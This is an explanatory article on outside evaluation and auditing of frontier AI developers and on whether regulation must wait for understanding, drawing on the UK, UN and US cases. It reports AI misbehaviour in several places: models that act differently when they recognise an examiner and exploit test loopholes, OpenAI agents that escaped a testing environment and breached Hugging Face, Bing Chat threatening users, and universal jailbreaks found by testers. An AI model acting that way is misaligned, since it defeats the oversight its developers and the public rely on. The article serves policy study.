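# Independent scrutiny of AI developers, and whether regulation must wait for understanding

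## Who examines AI developers, and the terms used

Independent scrutiny of AI developers is the examination of a company's AI systems or conduct by a third party, meaning someone who is neither the company nor one of its customers. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two main questions are who outside these companies should examine the risks of their systems, and whether a government must understand the systems before it regulates them. The questions are related because outside examination is one of the main ways a government can learn about a product it did not build.

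A developer holds most of the evidence about its own systems. Its staff see the training runs, the failed tests, the security logs and the models that are never released, while outsiders usually see the finished product and what the company chooses to publish. The developer also has a financial interest in how that evidence is interpreted. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. They add that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information.

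Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for withholding material: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Publishing it all would not be enough anyway, because much of it means little without an expert to interpret it. The usual proposal is therefore for an intermediary to examine the confidential material and tell the public what it shows, roughly as a financial auditor does with a company's accounts.

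### The examiners

AI developers normally examine their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess what a new model could do if misused, and then how well its safeguards hold. Outsiders have a supporting role in this account. They may confirm a result, apply independent methods or supply expertise that the company lacks.

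Some developers hire a contractor to do part of this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would red-team Anthropic's models (attack them to find weaknesses), assess how they behave and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under a strict definition, a large customer is not a third party.

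Nonprofit evaluators do not profit from the result. METR, one of them, examines AI companies with their permission and says it takes no money from frontier developers. But evaluators can be close to the industry in other ways. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too closely tied to the leading companies. According to the article, companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people who used to work for developers are well placed to judge a model.

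State institutes have public money and, in some cases, early access to models. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of such bodies. Its joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), nonetheless describes third-party evaluators as crucial. State institutes do not depend on developers for income, but they do depend on a government. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that, under a recent informal arrangement, its officials were to answer to a White House office.

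Licensed or accredited auditors need the approval of a higher body, which can in principle withdraw it. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited audits of AI. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), criticises a White House agreement with AI companies for a loophole in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm provides the services the article discusses, which is a reason to read it with some care. Several American proposals would go further and have a government approve private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI systems.

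Finally, some researchers examine products without being invited. They choose their own questions and have no contract for a company to end. Companies may still object to their methods, so experts at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* asked for legal protection for such work. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a simple test by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model had reason to think it was talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with apparent employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they are a problem for every examiner in this list, since a model that recognises its examiner may behave differently than it does with the public.

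### One model, four examinations

People in this field often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but the difference matters once a law requires one or the other. Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron, which can write software and operate a computer unaided.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Before Heron is released, for example, testers give it a hundred attempts at breaking into a practice network, and it succeeds in thirty. This result measures Heron's performance under the conditions of the test, and Heron might succeed forty times with better instructions or more time. The result doesn't determine whether thirty successes is acceptable.

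The developer then claims publicly that Heron refuses 99 in every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, and that only forty employees can access its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produced, which a thief would need to copy the model. An auditor reruns the refusal test with her own requests, reads the access logs and interviews the security staff. She reports that the first claim holds but the second does not, because some contractors also have accounts. This is an audit, a check of a developer's claims, systems or conduct against a stated standard, with a reported conclusion. Brundage and colleagues advocate more demanding audits that would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and require deep access to non-public information. They judged that this practice did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

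Heron's developer also has a safety framework, a published document on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. In it, the developer promises extra safeguards for any model that breaks into the practice network more than fifty times in a hundred, and promises to show the board the results two weeks before release. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its own framework, or a law, requires. Heron broke in thirty times in a hundred and the board saw the results on time, so the developer passes. A model that succeeds that often may still be dangerous, but the compliance auditor cannot object, because the framework requires extra safeguards only above fifty. The developer of a harmless model would fail the same audit if the test results reached the board a day late.

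Four months after release, Heron gets into another firm's server during a routine job for a customer. In an incident investigation, the investigator starts from that event and tries to find out what the model did, what led it to do so, which safeguard should have stopped it, and whether it could happen again. This requires material that the earlier examiners had little reason to request, such as the record of that session and the exact version of the model that was running.

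Real investigators may get much less. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

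### Four questions about the terms

Those terms limited what the investigators could learn even before they began, and the terms of an evaluation or audit do the same. They cover who chooses the examiner, who pays, what the examiner may see, and who controls publication. An examiner is independent to the extent that the developer does not control these four things.

At present, AI developers usually choose their own examiners. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers, and that experts see this as a concern. Companies will also do the hiring under the most recent American commitment, in which leading developers agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that chooses its examiner can replace it the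 next year. Brundage and colleagues would like standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

Payment raises a similar worry, and the standard warnings come from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and in the same announcement it said that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet. Its later criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. A global consulting firm can survive losing one client, whereas a small evaluator that lost the same contract might have to close. But the large firm may have other business with the developer to protect, as Accenture does.

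An examiner's access to a model is usually described on a scale. With black-box access, the examiner can only enter questions and read the replies. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, such as its weights and intermediate calculations. Grey-box access lies between them and might add, for example, the probability the model gave to each word it could have chosen. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Developers have reasons for caution, since Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access can allow an outsider to extract training data or train a rival model on the replies.

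The scale leaves out access to a company's records and staff. Heron's auditor found the contractors' accounts in a log, and she could not have found them through any amount of access to the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, would have both documents and people. But Chiodo expects them to find it hard to criticise colleagues who have become almost friends.

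Developers' public statements and their negotiations with evaluators seem to differ most over control of publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. In October two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive passages, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers its crucial property can be the same information a reader would need to judge the risk.

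### What a rule can demand

A government that wants to regulate AI developers can require disclosure, access, an audit, conformity with a safety standard, or approval before release. It needs to know more for some of these requirements than for others.

Disclosure duties require the least understanding of AI, because lawmakers can write them without knowing how a model works. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines one example, California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, a year after its passage. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains similar duties. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists reports on each model's risks and external evaluations, and notices of serious incidents, within two days where critical infrastructure is affected. Lawmakers still have to guess which facts will matter. SB 53 defines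 a "critical safety incident" around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, and leaves out model behaviour during an evaluation. The breach of Hugging Face fell outside this definition, so OpenAI had no duty under the law to report it.

An access rule requires a developer to open its systems or records to inspectors or researchers. Lawmakers can pass such a rule without knowing what the inspectors or researchers will find, but someone must be able to interpret the findings. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, which is part of their case for private auditors under public supervision.

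A law that requires audits must specify a standard to audit against. If that standard is the developer's own safety framework, lawmakers need to know very little about the technology, but the public gets a compliance audit with the same weakness as Heron's. If the law sets its own criteria, it can set them badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. Waiting for agreed criteria also has a drawback. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, observed that evaluations may be needed before standards exist, and that evaluators will then have to earn trust through the criteria and methods they use.

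A safety standard puts a limit on the product. It might forbid the sale of any model that breaks into the practice network more than ten times in a hundred. To set that limit, a regulator needs a test whose results track harm in the world, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor has in mind. The regulator must also decide how much harm to tolerate, which better science will not settle. The NTIA makes this point about discrimination, where law and social norms must determine which differences in treatment count as a problem before anyone can test for them.

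Prior approval is the most demanding of these rules. The product stays off the market until an authority is satisfied, so the authority must be able to judge from tests what will happen in use. American drug law works this way. Approval became mandatory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people in 1937, and Brundage and colleagues add that the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to further requirements for evidence that a drug is effective. Prior approval also puts the developer at a disadvantage when a model is poorly understood, because every unanswered question delays the release. Under a disclosure, access or audit rule, the model can remain on sale while people are still finding out what it does.

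## The argument that understanding must come before regulation

Some politicians, investors and researchers think governments should not impose binding rules on AI until scientists understand the systems, or at least their risks. Their argument is strongest against stricter rules, such as safety standards and prior approval. Two short pieces from 2023 are a good introduction to it, although neither recommends doing nothing in the meantime.

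### Two proposals from 2023

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, gave the argument its slogan in the title of *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023). He complained that AI companies published principles but no comparable facts. Dozens of organisations promised to avoid unfair bias but didn't say what they did when a system was less accurate for some skin colours. The companies had relevant information, since they already monitored their models, trained them to avoid offensive answers and attacked them to find weaknesses, but regulators could see very little of this work.

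O'Reilly wanted AI regulation to work like accounting. American companies report their finances under common rules that an independent board maintains. A government agency makes listed companies file the reports, and auditors check them. O'Reilly also noted that medieval merchants developed accounting for their own use, long before any government required it. He therefore argued that regulators should begin by making AI companies disclose the measurements and controls they already use, and turn the best of these into standards later.

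O'Reilly wanted compulsory disclosure, and he wrote that regulators shouldn't wait until AI systems "have run amok", though his title might suggest a case for delay. He accepted that some rules might have to come before industry practice where a decision is hard to undo, as with the spread of small models that anyone can run on a laptop. But he objected to rules that try to prevent every imagined harm in advance.

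The weak point in O'Reilly's argument is that it starts from AI companies' internal measurements. A medieval merchant had good reason to keep accurate books, because he lost money if they were wrong. An AI company measures what matters to the company, while many of the possible harms fall on other people. O'Reilly partly concedes this by citing Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who observed that harms to society as a whole require longer and broader measurement than companies usually carry out.

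Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that politicians lacked a basic understanding of AI, its speed of development and its main risks, and needed one before anyone rushed into "over-regulating". They proposed a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Computer scientists would run it and report regularly on which models existed, what they could do and where the technology might be in three years. The panel would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which its designers thought would prevent conflicts of interest. They hoped companies would report to it before any law required them to, but if companies refused, the panel would compile whatever was public.

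Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles for such a body in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Schmidt and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were among its seven authors. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave his own version of the argument the same week.

Suleyman and Amodei both ran AI companies at the time. Schmidt had already said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", as quoted in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. A panel may still be a good idea, but lawmakers' ignorance doesn't by itself favour leaving the companies in charge. It can also support other conclusions, such as that governments should hire more experts.

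### What became of the panel

By late 2026 two international bodies were doing roughly what Suleyman and Schmidt had described. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on it. The writers controlled the text and made no policy recommendations. An annual report soon proved too slow, so in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the first of a series of shorter updates between editions.

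The UN General Assembly created the other body, a scientific panel with 40 members, in August 2025. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces it to a recommendation from the Secretary-General's advisers, so it didn't come directly from the 2023 proposal. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Their three-year terms began in February 2026.

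The UN's AI panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments have less control over what it publishes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summaries, and that each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and neither governments nor the UN approve its findings. It can also issue short briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny. Its independence from industry is less clear, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

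Both bodies depend on evidence that others provide. The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, found that government experts still mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Suleyman and Schmidt had hoped that a trusted panel would encourage companies to be more open, but this finding suggests that it hasn't yet made much difference.

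The UN did not treat the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a reason to delay either. In the panel's press release for the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand", but also that the downsides of waiting were growing. UN News (2026) reported his message to governments as "do not wait".

### What the argument assumes

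Guterres could accept that governments need understanding and still oppose delay, because the case for delay also depends on four other assumptions. These are that a rule written in ignorance will probably miss the harm or cause a new one, that the mistake will be hard to undo, that knowledge will improve while the government waits, and that the damage in the meantime will be smaller than the damage from a bad rule.

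The worry about bad rules has some support. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Licensing, for example, could have this effect. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that the American government license the most capable systems. Brookings pointed out that a licence also keeps competitors out, so companies that already hold one have a reason to support the scheme. They might still defend it even if it later proved to do little for safety.

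Supporters of delay disagree about how much knowledge is enough. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a safety bill in 2024. Neither asked for a full explanation of how a model works, which is often what people have in mind when they say that nobody understands AI.

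### Waiting until scientists know how models work

Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Engineers choose a language model's structure and training method, but they don't write the steps it follows. Training adjusts a very large number of weights to improve the model's answers, so nobody designs the individual parts. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out afterwards what those parts do.

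The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes two of the methods researchers use. In one, they train a small program on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while working. The program estimates the answer to a specific question, such as whether the model is being honest. In the other, they read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is easier, but researchers still have to establish that the written reasoning faithfully reflects what led to the answer.

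The panel considers this work promising, but it expects "mature interpretability tools" only in the medium term, when it also expects networks of AI agents and robots with integrated AI. It also reports that there is no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. In late 2026, then, researchers can investigate particular questions about a model's internal state, but they can't explain its behaviour well enough to certify that it is safe. A government that waited until they could would have no date to plan for, and developers would keep releasing new models in the meantime.

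Outsiders can check an honesty detector on a closed model only if the developer lets them see the model's activations. Researchers may therefore need a rule requiring access before they can gain the understanding that supporters of this argument want before any regulation.

A regulator can often do its job without knowing how a product works. To get a drug approved, a manufacturer has to show in controlled trials that it helps patients and that its side effects are acceptable, but doesn't have to explain why it works. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still haven't settled how it acts on the brain. Much ordinary law doesn't require an explanation of mechanism either. Brookings recommended that regulators concentrate on AI's effects, many of which existing statutes already cover. If an employer's software illegally discriminates against applicants, a court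 can establish this from the hiring results.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect, however. An AI model, unlike a pill, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers also update their models after testing, whereas the pill sold in a pharmacy is the same as the one in the trial, and customers use models for tasks that nobody tested. Mechanistic understanding would be most useful in these cases, because an examiner who could read a model's internal state would rely less on its behaviour in tests. Regulators can do without knowing the mechanism when they have good tests of outcomes, so whether AI regulation must wait for understanding depends largely on whether such tests exist for AI.

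### Waiting until risk can be measured

A more moderate position is that binding limits should wait for tests that reliably measure risk. This is closer to what Casado and Newsom asked for. It is also easier to defend, because a legal limit based on a poor test may ban a safe product and permit a dangerous one.

Waiting may not produce better tests. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder since their previous edition, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that a model may have memorised the answers to a published test during training, and that many tests have become too easy. The best models answer about 95% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023, so the test can hardly distinguish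 a very capable model from a better one.

Agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, are even harder to assess. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it has a password and an internet connection, so the panel wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. Evaluators have made some progress by keeping more test questions private and building realistic environments in which a model has to carry out a task. But these environments cost more than question-and-answer tests, and few organisations have paid for enough of them, so evaluation could improve every year and still fall further behind the models.

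David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can change a technology's course fairly easily early on, but doesn't yet know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive.

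Some AI models would be much harder to control late than others. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, although this will hurt customers who have built products on it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has downloaded them can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for decisions about publishing a dangerous model's weights than for regulation of a service that a company can switch off.

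Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was concerned with control in general, whereas the evidence dilemma is mainly about timing and proof. Bengio and colleagues also make the downside of an early mistake explicit, which is fair to supporters of delay.

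Sometimes the evidence comes from an accident, as it did when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first brief, which it announced in September 2026. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. People who argue for delaying regulation can easily make that mistake.

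### Regulating in order to find out

Casper and colleagues treat missing evidence as a reason to pass certain laws rather than delay them. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules, because these rules produce the missing information.

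They list 15 such measures. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, commission third-party risk assessments, monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, and could protect employees who report violations. Lawmakers can adopt these measures without first deciding which risk is the most serious. O'Reilly's compulsory disclosures are the same kind of measure, despite the title of his essay.

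The case for compulsion is based on how companies behave without it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers learned little. Casper and colleagues also quote legal guidance warning companies that opposing lawyers may use written records of dangers in court. If companies follow such advice, they leave some evidence unrecorded and outsiders cannot request it later, which a duty to keep records would change.

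They also argue that a high standard of proof favours action on risks that are easy to measure and have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped engineers discount warnings about the next one. The companies that would have to obey the rules also employ or fund many of the people who study AI. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

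The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a tactic and that the party making it may already have the evidence, but it doesn't show that every such demand is insincere. Researchers without a financial interest also disagree about AI's largest risks, partly because some of the feared events have never happened. Opening a company's files would settle some questions about its tests and accidents, but it wouldn't reveal whether a future model will help someone start a pandemic.

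Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose, and its four research milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. Several of those researchers have since made more specific proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make developers tell the public more about their safety practices, track harm after release and protect good-faith researchers from account bans and lawsuits. They also recommend agreeing in advance how a government will respond if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a model will soon be able to help build a weapon might still agree on what should happen if it passes a certain test.

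The two camps are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Both would hold burdensome, hard-to-reverse restrictions to a higher standard and use the law to obtain information in the meantime. They still disagree about the downsides of collecting that information. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", because the worst outcome is unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for registration but less so for the whole list. Third-party assessments cost money and expose confidential material, and a poor assessment can reassure the public without good reason. Lawmakers can also ask for the wrong facts, as California did when its definition of a critical incident left out the Hugging Face breach.

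Industry also objects that disclosure will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues agree that it might, but only if the disclosures persuade lawmakers to act. They argue that a democracy has no good reason to protect itself from information about the products it uses.

### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers. A new AI system has a 0.3 probability of being harmful. If it is harmful, it does damage of 100. A rule would cost 10 and cut the damage to 40.

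If the government adopts the rule now, it pays 10 for certain and faces a 0.3 chance of the remaining damage of 40, so the average cost is 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22. If it never adopts the rule, the average cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The rule is therefore worth having even while nobody knows whether the system is harmful.

Now suppose that waiting reveals the truth. If the system is harmless, the government drops the idea and pays nothing. If it is harmful, the government adopts the rule late. It still pays 10 and suffers the 40 that the rule can't prevent, which makes 50. In addition, a share *w* of the harm has already occurred during the wait. The rule would have prevented damage of 60 if it had been there from the beginning, so the delay adds 60*w*. The average cost of waiting is

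0.3 × (60*w* + 50) = 18*w* + 15.

This is less than 22 only when *w* is below 7/18 (about 0.39). If a fifth of the harm occurs during the wait, the figure for waiting is 18.6, so waiting is the better choice. If half does, the figure is 24, and the government should have acted at once.

If the developer holds the evidence and nobody can make it share, the government learns nothing by waiting, and the probability stays at 0.3. Adopting the rule late then costs 22 + 18*w* on average and never adopting it costs 30, so waiting can't improve on the 22 that immediate action costs, however short the wait is. A rule that compels access can make waiting worthwhile again. If access costs 2 and reveals the truth, waiting costs 17 + 18*w* on average, which is less than immediate action costs when *w* is below about 0.28.

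The answer also depends on the probability of harm, which people disagree about most. If the probability is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the expected loss is 14 from adopting the rule now and 10 from never adopting it. Someone who believes the lower figure will reasonably oppose the rule until new evidence changes their estimate.

Finally, the example assumes that the government cannot recover the 10 once it has spent it. Suppose instead that the cost of the rule builds up at the same pace as the harm, and that the government can repeal the rule as soon as it learns that the system is harmless. At the original probability of 0.3, acting now then costs 7*w* + 15 on average. A rule adopted late would cost only 10(1 − *w*), so waiting costs 0.3 × (10(1 − *w*) + 40 + 60*w*) = 15*w* + 15 on average, which is higher however long the wait. Waiting then has no advantage, because the government can correct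 a mistaken rule as easily as it can adopt a late one. Collingridge himself recommended choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. Legislators can get a little closer to this case with a sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it.

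## The United Kingdom: a testing institute before a law

The United Kingdom is the clearest case of a government acting on the understanding-first argument. On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak (2023) set out his policy at the Royal Society in London in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were the ones building it, and that even they didn't always know what their models might become capable of. He added that they were competing to build the best models fastest, so the country shouldn't rely on them "marking their own homework".

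Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The government would study the technology first. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models to find out what each could do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better than they did then.

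Sunak held back partly for lack of understanding and partly on "a point of principle", that his government would always presume in favour of innovation. No amount of testing could remove the second reason. He also didn't say what the institute would have to find, or how much it would have to learn, before a law became appropriate.

Academics at Oxford replied the same day (University of Oxford, 2023). Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak was ignoring years of research into how AI works and what harm it does. A colleague wanted more resources for collecting data on systems already in use, and said regulation might be necessary if those who held the data would not share it. Casper and colleagues later made the same reply at greater length.

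### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. A smaller group of governments and the leading developers also agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The testing agreement was voluntary and did not specify how early a company should hand over a model, how much access testers should have, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

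Those gaps caused a dispute within months. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test their models before release, and that Google DeepMind had given it only partial access. Some companies had already asked how long the tests would take and how the institute would respond to a bad result. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to carry out, and Meta objected to repeating the tests in every country that wanted them. The wording agreed at Bletchley was loose enough that a company could withhold a model from the institute without clearly breaking its commitment.

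Access then improved, and by the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The voluntary system therefore produced cooperation, but later than the government had implied and on terms that each company had to accept individually.

### An institute without powers

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside government, with no power to license a model, fine a developer or stop a release. It lists its main work as testing leading systems before public release, advising policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researching ways to make AI safer, for which it has given out more than £15 million in grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing skilled technical staff into government for less than companies pay, and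 with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

The institute's scope has narrowed since 2023. Sunak wanted it to study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute to better reflect its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its findings will therefore be more useful for drafting a law on dangerous capabilities than for one on problems such as unfair hiring software.

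The institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

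Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners. The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the request and the reversal. In UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), a written answer from December, a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the institute was still testing the world's most capable models before deployment.

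A British law would have helped with only one of these problems. Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, and Anthropic would then have had to choose between handing over Mythos 5.1 and keeping it off the British market. But Parliament has no authority over the White House. Under a compulsory scheme, a company that received the September request would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and it would probably have obeyed its own.

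### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised the results in December 2025. One set of tests measured hacking skill on tasks of graded difficulty. In early 2024 the best models completed about a tenth of the apprentice-level tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. Another set measured safeguards. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests it is supposed to refuse, and found one in every system they examined. But jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

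These results are good evidence that capabilities were rising fast and that some companies had made their safeguards much stronger, though none had made them secure. They are weaker evidence about harm, because completing an exercise isn't the same as breaking into a defended network, and an expert who spends seven hours on a jailbreak isn't a typical user.

The hacking tests soon became too easy. By late 2026 two OpenAI tools had beaten the institute's hardest test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

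Other work bears more directly on what a rule should say. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of protein models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers found that removing dangerous material from the training data made such a model safer and left its other abilities largely intact, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, the further training that a user can give a model after downloading it. This suggests that a rule requiring developers to filter their data would not be enough on its own for models with public weights.

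The institute's most general conclusion came in a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited in Parliament on 30 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the institute thought that AI improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It was highly uncertain, but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

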